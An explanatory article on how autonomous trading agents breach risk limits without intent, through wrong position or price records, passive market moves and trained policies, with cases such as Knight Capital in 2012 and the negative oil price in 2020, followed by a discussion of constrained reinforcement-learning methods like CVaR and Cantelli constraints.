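# Unintended breaches of risk limits by autonomous trading agents

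## Trading agents, risk limits and breaches

A trading agent is software that chooses orders and sends them to a financial market without a person approving each one. Its owner, its broker and the exchange set risk limits, which are maximum values for the account's position, leverage, losses or order flow. A breach occurs whenever one of these quantities exceeds its limit, whatever the cause. Some breaches are accidents in which the agent follows its rule exactly and nobody has tampered with it, but the account still holds or loses more than its limits allow.

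Professional trading without any algorithm is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Algorithmic trading is a wider legal category than "trading agent". Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader then approves the order.

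### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. A simple agent of this kind buys when the price crosses above its moving average. Another splits a large purchase into small orders and spreads them over the day.

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent observes to the trade it makes. The second kind of agent learns its policy through reinforcement learning. The software trades repeatedly in a simulated market, often one built from past prices, and receives a numerical reward after each step, such as the profit. The training procedure shifts the policy towards trades that earned higher rewards. The result is usually a neural network, which need not be large. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes fast controllers with fewer than 100,000 parameters that work within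 microseconds to milliseconds.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A general-purpose model reads prices, news and the state of the account, then calls tools, such as functions that fetch a quote or place an order. Even a light language model needs hundreds of milliseconds to respond, so these agents trade more slowly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet in which each agent chose to buy, sell or observe about every five minutes.

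Brokers have quickly opened their systems to such agents. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a September 2026 review in which 7 of 14 brokers ran their own server for agents. Wang and Saxena also scored 26 options-trading systems, 17 of which could execute trades with no mandatory human step. The authority to place orders separates these systems from a research assistant built on the same model. A read-only agent may leak information or embarrass its owner, as *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out, but it cannot breach a position limit.

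### From decision to fill

The order path is the chain of software that an order passes through between the agent's decision and the market. An example account has $100,000 of equity, the amount that would remain after all borrowing was repaid. It holds 1,500 shares of a stock priced at $100, and the target under the agent's policy is now 1,900 shares.

First the agent's software turns that target into an order to buy 400 shares at no more than $100.20 each and cancel any unfilled shares at the close. Xia and colleagues warn that evaluations often skip this step and treat the target as though the account already held it, which hides delays, costs and missing liquidity.

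The order then goes through one or more order checks, which are tests outside the agent that can reject it before it reaches the market. The same check may be applied several times along the way. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, gives the example of a cap on order size. A trading firm applies a cap to stay within its own risk tolerance, a broker to hold a customer to agreed limits, and an exchange to keep out orders too big for the market to absorb. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a study of ten firms by the UK's conduct regulator, found that at many of them an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's internal gateway.

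The order waits at the exchange for a match. A fill is a trade that completes all or part of the order. Suppose 250 of the 400 shares fill. The exchange reports the fill, the agent's record rises to 1,750 shares, and the other 150 remain as an open order. If the agent now compares 1,750 with its target of 1,900 without counting the open order, it will send a second order for 150. If both orders fill, the account will hold 2,050 shares worth $205,000, more than twice its equity, even though the policy's target was 1,900 throughout.

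### The main limits

The table gives each limit as a quantity to measure and an illustrative setting for this small account.

| Limit | Quantity that must stay within it | Illustrative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Shares, contracts or notional (market value) in one order | 500 shares |
| Price band | Gap between the order's price and a reference price, divided by the reference price | 2% |
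| Position | Shares held plus open buy orders (for a long position) | 2,000 shares |
| Leverage | Total notional divided by equity | 2 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | Loss not exceeded with a stated probability over a stated period | $8,000 at 99% over one day |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average loss in the worst stated share of cases | $9,000 over the worst 1% of days |
| Drawdown | Highest past account value minus current value, divided by the highest past value | 5% |
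| Order rate | Messages sent per second | 10 |

Risk limits vary widely in practice. Regulation T, the US rule on buying stock with borrowed money, caps initial leverage at 2 to 1. The PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, penalized Citigroup's London trading arm in a *Final Notice* (2024), which mentions an exchange that rejected any single order above €20 million. The notice also records that Citigroup capped each stock within a basket of shares at $2 billion and later cut the cap to $250 million.

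The position limit counts open orders because of cases like the 2,050 shares above. It applies to the worst-case position, which is what the account would hold if every open order on one side filled. FIA recommends testing this position against the limit whenever an agent sends or changes an order, even if the open orders could not trade at current prices. FIA's one exception to order-rate limits is for cancellations, which a throttle should never reject.

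Unlike the other limits, VaR and CVaR need a model of how prices move. Suppose the account holds $190,000 of stock whose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5%. The 99% one-day VaR is then 2.33 × 0.015 × $190,000, or about $6,600. CVaR, the average of the losses beyond that point, is about $7,600. If the standard deviation doubles, both figures double, and the account exceeds both limits even though it holds the same shares. The accuracy of the figures also depends on the model's assumptions. Xia and colleagues note that these measures assume stable return distributions and known correlations between assets.

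Order size, price band and order rate describe the messages an agent sends, so software can test them one message at a time. Position also depends on which orders have filled. Leverage, VaR, CVaR and drawdown depend on market prices, which keep moving after the last order has gone through. FIA similarly distinguishes pre-trade controls, which test orders, from credit controls, which brokers calculate after trades because a customer may use several systems and brokers. It calls the intraday position limit a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading because an accurate starting position is hard to obtain in time.

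### Limits that block, warn or only instruct

The protection that a leverage limit of 2 gives an account depends on how the limit is enforced. The strongest form of enforcement is a hard block. The PRA explains that in Citigroup's order system, a hard block stopped a trade and no individual trader could override it. A soft block raised an alert, which the trader could dismiss and go ahead with the trade. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. It does not count a block as hard if a trading desk can lift it, or if a trader can get round it by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones.

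Soft blocks are designed for a human trader who reads the alert. ESMA recommends that overriding one require active input from the trader, such as retyping the order's details. A trading agent has no trader at the screen, so the limit has no effect on the order unless a monitoring desk responds to the alert or the agent's own code treats it as a stop.

A limit that exists only as an instruction, such as a line in a language model's prompt forbidding leverage above 2, is weaker still. The model may comply every time, but nothing blocks the order if it doesn't. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cites earlier work that found such guidance unreliable, and describes a prediction-market agent whose software checks every order outside the prompt. The software caps trade size, total exposure and exposure to each event, closes positions that have lost too much, and blocks new positions once drawdown passes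 a threshold.

Of the 22 systems in Wang and Saxena's sample that could place orders, only 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. The sample covers only options agents, and they scored public documentation and code, so the count would miss any check that a broker keeps private.

A training penalty is the counterpart of an instruction for a learned policy. The developer might set the reward to profit − λ × max(0, leverage − 2), where λ is the penalty for each unit of leverage above the limit of 2. If λ is $1,000, a move to leverage of 2.1 reduces the reward by $100. If the extra stock brings an expected profit of $150, the breach still raises the expected reward, and training pushes the policy towards it. A larger λ makes such breaches rarer, but the penalty applies only during training and can't block an order once the policy is live.

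### A breach without an order

Suppose the agent in the example reaches its target. The account now has $100,000 of equity and $190,000 of stock, with $90,000 borrowed. Leverage is 1.9 against a limit of 2, and every order has passed its checks.

The stock falls 10%, which reduces the value of the shares from $190,000 to $171,000. The debt is still $90,000, so equity falls from $100,000 to $81,000. Leverage, the value of the shares divided by equity, rises from 1.9 to 2.11 even though the agent has sent no orders, because equity falls by 19% and the shares by only 10%.

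A much smaller fall is enough to reach the limit. If leverage starts at L and the limit is M, the fall that brings the account exactly to the limit is

(M − L) ÷ (L × (M − 1)).

With L at 1.9 and M at 2, this gives 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or about 5.3%. An account that starts with L at 1.8 can absorb a price fall of 11.1%, and one that starts at 1.5 can absorb 33.3%. An account with L at 1.9 reaches a 5% drawdown limit even sooner, after a price fall of only 2.6% if it is at its peak when the fall begins.

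This is a passive breach, meaning one caused by price moves or outside events rather than by a new order from the agent. The CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, uses the same word for investment funds in its Circular 24/856 of 2024. One of its examples is a fall in market prices that reduces the net asset value a limit refers to. Its category is narrower, though, because it classes a breach as active if it came from an IT failure, or if it was foreseeable or avoidable and nobody acted. A breach by an account that was 5.3% away from its leverage limit could therefore count as active, since stocks do fall by that much. Under either definition, no order triggered the breach, so a check that runs only on new orders would not have run.

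### What "correct under training" means

Developers often say that a policy keeps its limits. They base this claim on a particular set of data, and they may mean either that the policy did not breach a limit on any day in that data or only that some average stayed acceptable. If a policy's leverage is 1.8 on 900 simulated days and 3 on another 100, its average leverage is 1.92, which is below a limit of 2 even though the policy breached that limit on 100 days.

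Even the strict form does not cover conditions absent from the training data. Suppose the worst daily fall in that data was 4%, and the policy starts each day at leverage of 1.9. Leverage rises to 1.97 on the worst day, so the training data contains no breach. A later fall of 6% would raise leverage to 2.02 and breach the limit, even with no error in the policy's code. Training could not have penalised the policy for this because no fall that large occurred in the data.

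The same holds for fixed-rule agents whose designers chose the settings by trial on past prices, and for a language-model agent whose developer tested prompts on a few months of market history. Distribution shift is the gap between the market data an agent was trained on and the data it meets in use. An edge case is a rare condition that design, training and testing all failed to cover. Xia and colleagues observe that fast learned systems struggle outside their training distribution and may keep applying outdated patterns after the market's structure changes. Firms try to narrow the gap by testing algorithms on past and hypothetical crises. The FCA found that some firms used too narrow a range of scenarios.

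### Where breaches begin

An accidental breach can start in three ways. The agent's record of its orders, prices or positions may be wrong, as with the overlooked order for 150 shares or, on a much larger scale, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. The record may be right, but the policy may choose a trade that breaks a limit because conditions differ from those in its training. Exposure may also change without a new trade, even when the record and the last trade were both sound. A sharp fall in prices can cause all three problems within minutes, because it raises leverage, delays fill reports and creates conditions that a learned policy was not trained on.

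Deliberate rule-breaking and attacks differ from unintended breaches because the person behind them looks for gaps in the controls and tries another route when one is closed. That person might be a trader who hides losses, or an outsider who plants false text for a language-model agent to read (the main concern of Wang and Saxena).

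## When the system's record of orders, prices or positions is wrong

A trading agent works from records of its positions, its orders and market prices. If a record is wrong, the agent can follow its policy exactly and still place an order that breaches a limit. An order check that reads the same record will pass that order.

### How a false position turns into orders

Suppose an agent's target is T shares, its record shows a holding of R, and the account actually holds P. The agent orders T − R shares. Once the order fills, the account holds P + T − R shares, which misses the target by P − R, the error in the record.

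A lost fill report can take the example account past its 2,000-share limit, just as the overlooked open order did. If the account holds its target of 1,900 shares but the report of a 150-share fill is lost, the agent's record shows only 1,750. The agent then orders another 150 shares to reach its target. An order check that uses the same record calculates a position of 1,900 and allows the order, which takes the account to 2,050 shares when it fills.

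The size of the original error matters much less than whether new fills reach the record. If the record updates correctly with the new fill, it shows 1,900 and the buying stops, with the account only 50 shares over its limit. If the record is stuck at 1,750, the agent sends the same order on every cycle, and the check approves each one based on the same wrong sum. After ten cycles the account holds 3,400 shares.

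*TradeTrap* (2025) tested two language-model agents in a simulated market by giving them false position data. Whenever an agent looked up its position, the test code returned a false holding, while a separate log kept the true one. The tampering was deliberate, but an accidental fault could give an agent the same false numbers.

The first agent, which chose its own tools and steps, always saw a holding of zero in one asset, so it kept buying more. It used 88% of its capital, up from 75% in the normal run. Its return also rose, from 7.8% to 9.8%, so a developer who looked only at profit would have seen an improvement.

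The second agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, and its record always showed the same positive holding. It sold at each rebalancing and, because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), built up an ever larger short position in a rising market. Its positions reached 647% of its capital, compared with 21% in the normal run, and its $5,000 fell to $1,929. Its cash balance grew throughout because short sales bring in cash, which may explain why its positions grew so much larger than those of the first agent, whose purchases used up cash.

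### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million on them. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

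The router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems. It split each one into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. No person approved the child orders, so SMARS was a trading agent, though its policy was simple.

An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, had once done this job for some orders. A counter added up the shares that had filled and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, for use in another application. Power Peg could still run after that change, but it would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest it.

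In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new retail order program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

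When customers' orders for the program arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares had already been filled. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders from customers, which produced over 4 million fills in 154 stocks. The fills totaled more than 397 million shares, an average of almost 1.9 million per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Its trading also moved the market, with prices changing by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

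### Why Knight's limits did not stop the orders

Knight had limits and order checks, but most of the checks ran before orders reached SMARS, its order router. They tested the parent orders, which had nothing wrong with them. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. One control limited the price of child orders to within 9.5% of the best quote in the market, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction.

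The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account. Among other things, this account held fills that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled customer order, so its growth was direct evidence of the fault. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion gross, over 3,000 times the account's $2 million gross limit. SMARS kept sending orders because the limit was not connected to an automatic block. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, and its trading groups' position limits did not count open orders.

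The remaining safeguard was the staff who watched positions. Senior employees saw the 33 Account growing at the open, but because it received positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the increase came from. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

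Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of pre-market orders had triggered them, starting at about 8:01. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by building the emails into its monitoring or by doing a simple second check of the installation.

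One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that took effect when certain strategies exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight's 2011 compliance review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send.

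While orders were still going out, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The new code was an obvious possible cause on its first morning in use, and the staff had no record showing that one server had never received it. The SEC gives no separate figure for the losses this step added.

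### A true price rejected as an error

A system's record of prices can also be wrong. On 20 April 2020 the main US crude oil futures contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel, so holders were paying others to take it. Bloomberg (2021) reported that traders blamed the negative price on storage problems and the economic slowdown caused by the coronavirus.

Customers of the broker Interactive Brokers held two related contracts that took their final price from this contract. On 3, 8 and 15 April, the exchange operator CME had issued notices about possible negative prices. According to *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settlement order from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, the firm was already testing the necessary changes but had not switched them on for oil futures.

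Its price feed therefore rejected the negative prices as errors. Customers could not see them, and once the price was below zero they could not enter orders to close their positions. The firm's credit system did not receive the prices either, so it overvalued the accounts. It normally closed positions automatically when an account's collateral ran short, but it did not start closing them this time because, on its figures, the accounts still had enough.

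A second fault let customers take on more risk as the price fell. Interactive Brokers normally required $8,462.50 of margin, or collateral, to open one of the contracts, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's notional value, which fell with the price. The cap makes sense for an asset whose price cannot fall below zero, because a buyer can then lose no more than the notional value, but oil's price did fall below zero that day.

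The contract covers 1,000 barrels, so the cap took effect once oil fell below about $8.46. A hypothetical customer with $84,625 could normally open ten contracts. At $2.50 a barrel, the software required only $2,500 per contract, so the same customer could open 33. By settlement, a customer who bought at that price would have lost $40,130 per contract, or about $401,000 on ten contracts and $1.32 million on 33. The CFTC confirms that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal margin would have allowed.

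Customers lost over $82.57 million. Interactive Brokers compensated 272 of them and paid a $1.75 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Bloomberg reported that the firm said it had paid $102 million in restitution.

As far as the order shows, no trading agent chose these positions. But an agent that calculated its leverage from the same broker's account value would have concluded that it was within its limit when its true leverage was far above it.

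### False prices accepted as true

A looser price filter would have accepted the negative oil prices, but it would also have accepted more real errors. On 19 January 2026, a faulty database migration at Paradex, a cryptocurrency exchange, set the price of bitcoin to $0. Automatic liquidations then wiped out thousands of leveraged positions before the exchange halted trading and reversed the transactions (Invezz, 2026).

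Knight had made a similar mistake ten months before the Power Peg failure. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that one system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

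A filter that checks one price at a time can't distinguish the oil case from the bitcoin case, because both prices looked impossible, though only the bitcoin price was false. A second source could have shown this, since bitcoin was still trading far above zero on other markets and the exchange was publishing the negative oil price. The harm from a wrong rejection also depends on what the software does next. If it treats the price as unknown and stops opening positions, it misses some trades, but Interactive Brokers' software kept accepting new positions.

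A system can also calculate a wrong figure by combining correct numbers from different dates. This happened on 10 March 2026 at Aave, a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers put up collateral such as wstETH, a token whose exchange rate against another token, stETH, slowly rises as wstETH earns interest. To guard against manipulated prices, Aave caps the rate it accepts. It calculates the cap by taking the rate on an earlier date and adding an allowance for growth since then.

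Chaos Labs's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how the cap came out too low. The firm's automated process tried to raise the starting rate from about 1.1572 to 1.2282, the value from seven days before. A safety rule on the blockchain allowed an increase of only 3% every three days, so the rate stopped at 1.1919. The date used with that rate had no such limit and moved to seven days before, as planned. The formula then added a week's growth to a rate that was much more than a week old and produced a cap of about 1.1939, about 2.85% below the market rate.

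Aave valued the collateral at the cap, which was low enough to trigger the liquidation of about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, across 34 accounts. The borrowers had done nothing to cause this, and their collateral was sufficient at the true rate.

Chaos Labs described this as a configuration problem rather than a design flaw. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply from another risk adviser to Aave, blamed the automated process for producing settings that the blockchain's rules did not allow. LlamaRisk's argument is more convincing, because the 3% rule was public and fixed. LlamaRisk also pointed out that this was the first update from a newly deployed risk agent, and that comparing the new cap with the live rate beforehand would have exposed the error. The agent changed a number that other software acted on, and sent no trades itself.

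### A correct balance that the agent misread

Language-model agents can lose records in another way, because some of their information about an account may exist only in the current conversation. Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a social media account, access to trading software and a cryptocurrency wallet in which its developer, Nik Pash, had put $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who asked for money.

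The developer, writing as pashpashpash, described what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters its model provider allowed. The provider then rejected every further request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's software had a routine for saving important facts to disk, but it never ran, because it was triggered only when a conversation grew too long and it needed a working model.

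The files on disk survived, including the agent's personality and notes, but none of them recorded the 52 million tokens. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of buying and giving away tokens from them, but did not learn what the wallet already held.

On 22 February 2026, a stranger asked an agent for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), worth about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and then checked its balance. It mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all to the stranger.

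The balance was correct, but the agent didn't have the balance from before the purchase, so reading the wallet again would not have helped. It could have recorded the earlier balance and subtracted it from the later one, or used the number of tokens in the trade confirmation.

Reports differ on the value of what the agent gave away. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at about $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives about $250,000, citing the agent's own statement. The recipient reportedly sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers, according to SolanaFloor. A limit on notional value would run into the same difficulty, because price times quantity was about eleven times what the quick sale raised.

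The tokens were transferred directly from one wallet to another, not traded on a market, so a check on the size or price of orders would not have caught the transfer. Pash mentions no cap on transfers, so the agent may not have breached any risk limit. The case is included because a trading agent that restarts without a record of its earlier position can just as easily mistake an old holding for a new fill.

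### Limits and exposures computed from different data

Software enforces a limit by comparing two numbers, and the comparison is valid only if both describe the same account at the same moment. Knight's $2 million limit applied to an account that SMARS never checked. Interactive Brokers set margin from a notional value that could not go below zero, although customers' losses depended on a price that could become negative. Aave compared current debt with collateral valued at an outdated rate. Lobstar Wilde decided to give about $300 but took the number of tokens to send from a balance that included much more.

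The order check needs a source that the agent doesn't maintain, such as the fills reported by the exchange. In the example of the 150 missing shares, the agent and the check used the same incorrect record, so both were wrong. An outside source can fail too, as Interactive Brokers' price feed did, so a person or program has to compare the records and act when they differ. At Knight, part of the order system had the correct fills all along, but nothing compared this second record with what SMARS was sending.

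Trading firms make this comparison, called reconciliation, against their brokers' records every day, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents. Daily reconciliation can find a missing fill before the next morning, but Knight's whole failure took 45 minutes. An agent with a stuck record, limited to 500 shares an order and ten orders a second, could buy 5,000 shares in one second, which is two and a half times the example account's position limit.

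Comparing records more often brings false alarms, because fill reports take time to arrive and two accurate systems will often disagree for a moment. The software therefore has to allow for orders in transit, or wait briefly before it treats a difference as a fault. It is unknown how well this would work for language-model agents. Ren and colleagues found few studies that examined an agent's own records, and none that reconciled them with a broker's or a blockchain's records while deliberately introducing faults. Research on operational failures in these agents has mostly used deliberate attacks, and has paid much less attention to ordinary problems such as outages and model updates.

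## Why a trained policy can break limits it kept in training

A policy can break a limit even when its records of positions, orders and prices are correct. Developers can build a limit into reinforcement learning in several ways, from a simple penalty to a constraint on the worst losses. Each method controls a statistic, such as an average, across the markets in the training data, so the policy can still breach the limit on a single trade or in a different market.

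### A penalty is a price

A policy gains from breaching a limit whenever the extra profit exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 reward points and a trade that breaches the limit earns 5,000 in a rare market state, the policy that maximizes reward makes the trade every time that state occurs. If the state occurs once in several years, a test on a few months of data will probably contain no breach.

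A penalty of 6,000 points would stop that trade, but it would also discourage harmless ones. A trade with a 2% chance of a breach would carry an average penalty of 120 points, so the policy would reject it if the expected profit were only 100.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a penalty sets the trade-off between reward and a limited quantity such as risk, but does not set the level that quantity reaches. The developer therefore has to guess a penalty, train the policy, measure the result and try again. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network had to work with half of its parameters, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs.

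Sometimes no penalty of this kind works. Suppose expected profit is 100 × leverage², leverage can be anything from 0 to 4, the limit is 2, and the developer charges a fixed number of points for each unit of leverage. If the charge is below 400, the best choice is leverage of 4. If it is above 400, the best choice is 0. No charge leads to leverage of 2, the most profitable choice within the limit. Charging only for leverage above 2, as in the formula given earlier, works once the charge exceeds 600 points per unit, but the developer still has to find that threshold. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

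Some systems vary the penalty with market conditions. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) describes a trading policy that loses reward whenever its drawdown grows, and loses more when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US stocks, is above its usual level. Even in stressed markets, a large enough expected profit still outweighs the penalty.

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often trained policies broke a set of investment rules. The policies divided money among ten funds that held shares, bonds or commodities, and six rules changed with the state of the market. Shares had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could comply throughout. The policies were trained on data from 2005 to 2020, then tested on data from 2021 to 2026 with no safety layer to correct their trades.

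Policies trained only for return broke the rules on 96% to 98% of test days. Adding a penalty to the reward cut this to 33.4%. The researchers' own method cut it to 4.8% by including in the training objective an estimate of the probability that the policy's trades satisfy all six rules. That rate still leaves about twelve trading days a year in breach. The policy received a label for the current market state but no measure of how certain the label was, so its input gave no warning when one state was giving way to another.

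### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the profit. At each step the market and the account are in some state, the policy chooses a trade, and the software records a reward r and a cost c. The aim is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E is the average over all the ways the market might move. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and d is the cost budget. For a leverage limit, c can be 1 on any day when leverage exceeds 2, and 0 on other days. Over a year of 250 trading days without discounting, a budget of d = 2.5 allows breaches on 1% of days on average.

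The most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. The policy trains on reward minus λ × cost, and after each round the software updates λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. If the policy averages 6 breach days against a budget of 2.5, and η is 10, λ rises by 35. If the average later falls to 1, λ falls by 15, and the policy can pursue profit more freely.

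With the Lagrangian method, the developer states the limit directly instead of guessing the penalty that produces it. Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. Every fixed penalty they tried either fell short of the target or overshot it. The Lagrangian method reached the target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

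The method still controls only an average. Yıldız and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost lets high returns offset breaches at some exchange rate, which a real investment mandate does not allow. Setting d to zero would remove the allowance for breaches, since their average count can be zero only if there are none. But the usual proofs that the method finds the right answer assume that some policy has a cost strictly below d, and no policy can have fewer than zero breaches.

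The adjustment also ends when training does, so λ does not rise if breaches become more common in live trading.

### An average can hide a disaster

The choice of cost matters as much as the budget. Suppose the cost is the daily loss, and its average must stay below 2%. A policy that loses 1% on 99 days and 40% on one day has a mean loss of (99 × 1% + 40%) ÷ 100 = 1.39%. It satisfies the constraint, although it lost 40% of the account in a day. (These are losses on bad days, so the example ignores profits.)

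Value at risk (VaR) can also miss the 40% loss. This policy's 99% VaR is only 1%, because it loses no more than 1% on 99% of days. CVaR averages the losses in the tail, so it includes the 40% loss. The worst 5% of days consist of that loss and four losses of 1%, which gives a 95% CVaR of 8.8%. The worst 1% consists of the 40% loss alone, so the 99% CVaR is 40%.

Training software needs CVaR in a form that it can optimize without sorting the losses first. The standard formula is

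CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(0, loss − t)] ÷ ε },

where ε is the share of worst cases, such as 0.05. The best t is the VaR, here 1%. Only the bad day exceeds it, by 39 percentage points, and this happens 1% of the time, so the average excess is 0.39%. Dividing by 0.05 gives 7.8%, and adding t gives 8.8% again.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, combined this formula with the Lagrangian method. They trained simulated robots to navigate and counted safety violations in the last ten evaluation episodes of each task. Across four tasks, an unconstrained policy averaged 38 to 207 violations per episode, while their policy had none. Their policy earned 89% less reward than the unconstrained one on one task and 35% and 38% less on two others, but more on the fourth. Ten episodes are too few to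 rule out rare violations, and the robots were evaluated in the same environment they were trained in.

Their constraint applies CVaR to single steps, not to the total over an episode. A trading policy that loses 1% every day for twenty days has a daily CVaR of 1% but a drawdown of about 18%. A developer who wants to limit drawdown has to constrain drawdown itself, or losses over a longer period.

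### Chance constraints and Cantelli's inequality

A chance constraint limits the probability of a breach: P(loss > ℓ) ≤ ε, where ℓ is the limit. This is the same as requiring VaR to stay within ℓ. With ℓ at 2% and ε at 5%, the policy in the example passes, since it loses more than 2% on only 1% of days. It would still pass if it lost 90% on those days, because the constraint limits how often breaches happen, not how large they are. Requiring CVaR to stay within ℓ is stricter, so any policy that meets that requirement also meets the chance constraint.

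Breaches are rare events, so a direct count of them gives the training software little to learn from. Cantelli's inequality offers an upper bound on their probability that uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss:

P(loss ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² ÷ (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for any ℓ above μ.

Suppose the mean loss is 2%, the standard deviation is 2% and the limit is 8%. The upper bound on the probability of a breach is 4 ÷ (4 + 36), or 10%. The limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so if losses followed a normal distribution, the probability would be about 0.13%.

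These figures differ by a factor of about 75 because the bound holds for a distribution of any shape. The bound cannot be lowered without assuming something about that shape. An account that loses 8% in one period out of ten and 1.33% in the other nine has the same mean and standard deviation, and it reaches the limit 10% of the time.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) built a training method on this inequality in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. To keep the probability of a breach at or below 2%, the method requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. They tested it on three simulated tasks, none of them financial: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a grid of icy tiles. Unconstrained policies breached the limit in 31% to 69% of episodes, compared with 1.5% to 3.8% for a method based on CVaR and 0.2% to 1.6%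 for theirs.

Because of the extra margin, the Cantelli policies received roughly a third less reward than the CVaR policies on each task. Despite the margin, about 13% of the training runs on two of the tasks ended above the 2% target.

The normal distribution estimated breach probabilities poorly in the same experiments. For the walking robot, a normal curve with the measured mean and standard deviation gave a probability about two million times too low. Daily market returns also take extreme values more often than a normal curve predicts, so a developer who uses the curve to convert a standard deviation into a breach probability is likely to get a figure that is much too low.

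### Few observations in the tail

All of these quantities are estimated from data, and the tail contains the least data. Of 1,000 simulated episodes, about 50 fall in the worst 5% and only 10 in the worst 1%. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is proportional to 1 ÷ (εN), where ε is the tail fraction (0.05 for a 95% CVaR) and N is the number of episodes. With the same data, the typical relative error of a 99% CVaR is therefore more than twice that of a 95% CVaR.

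A noisy risk estimate does more harm in training than in a report, because training selects policies that score well. Among many similar policies, it will favour one whose ten worst episodes happened to be mild. Counting breaches directly also leaves training with fewer examples to learn from as the policy becomes safer.

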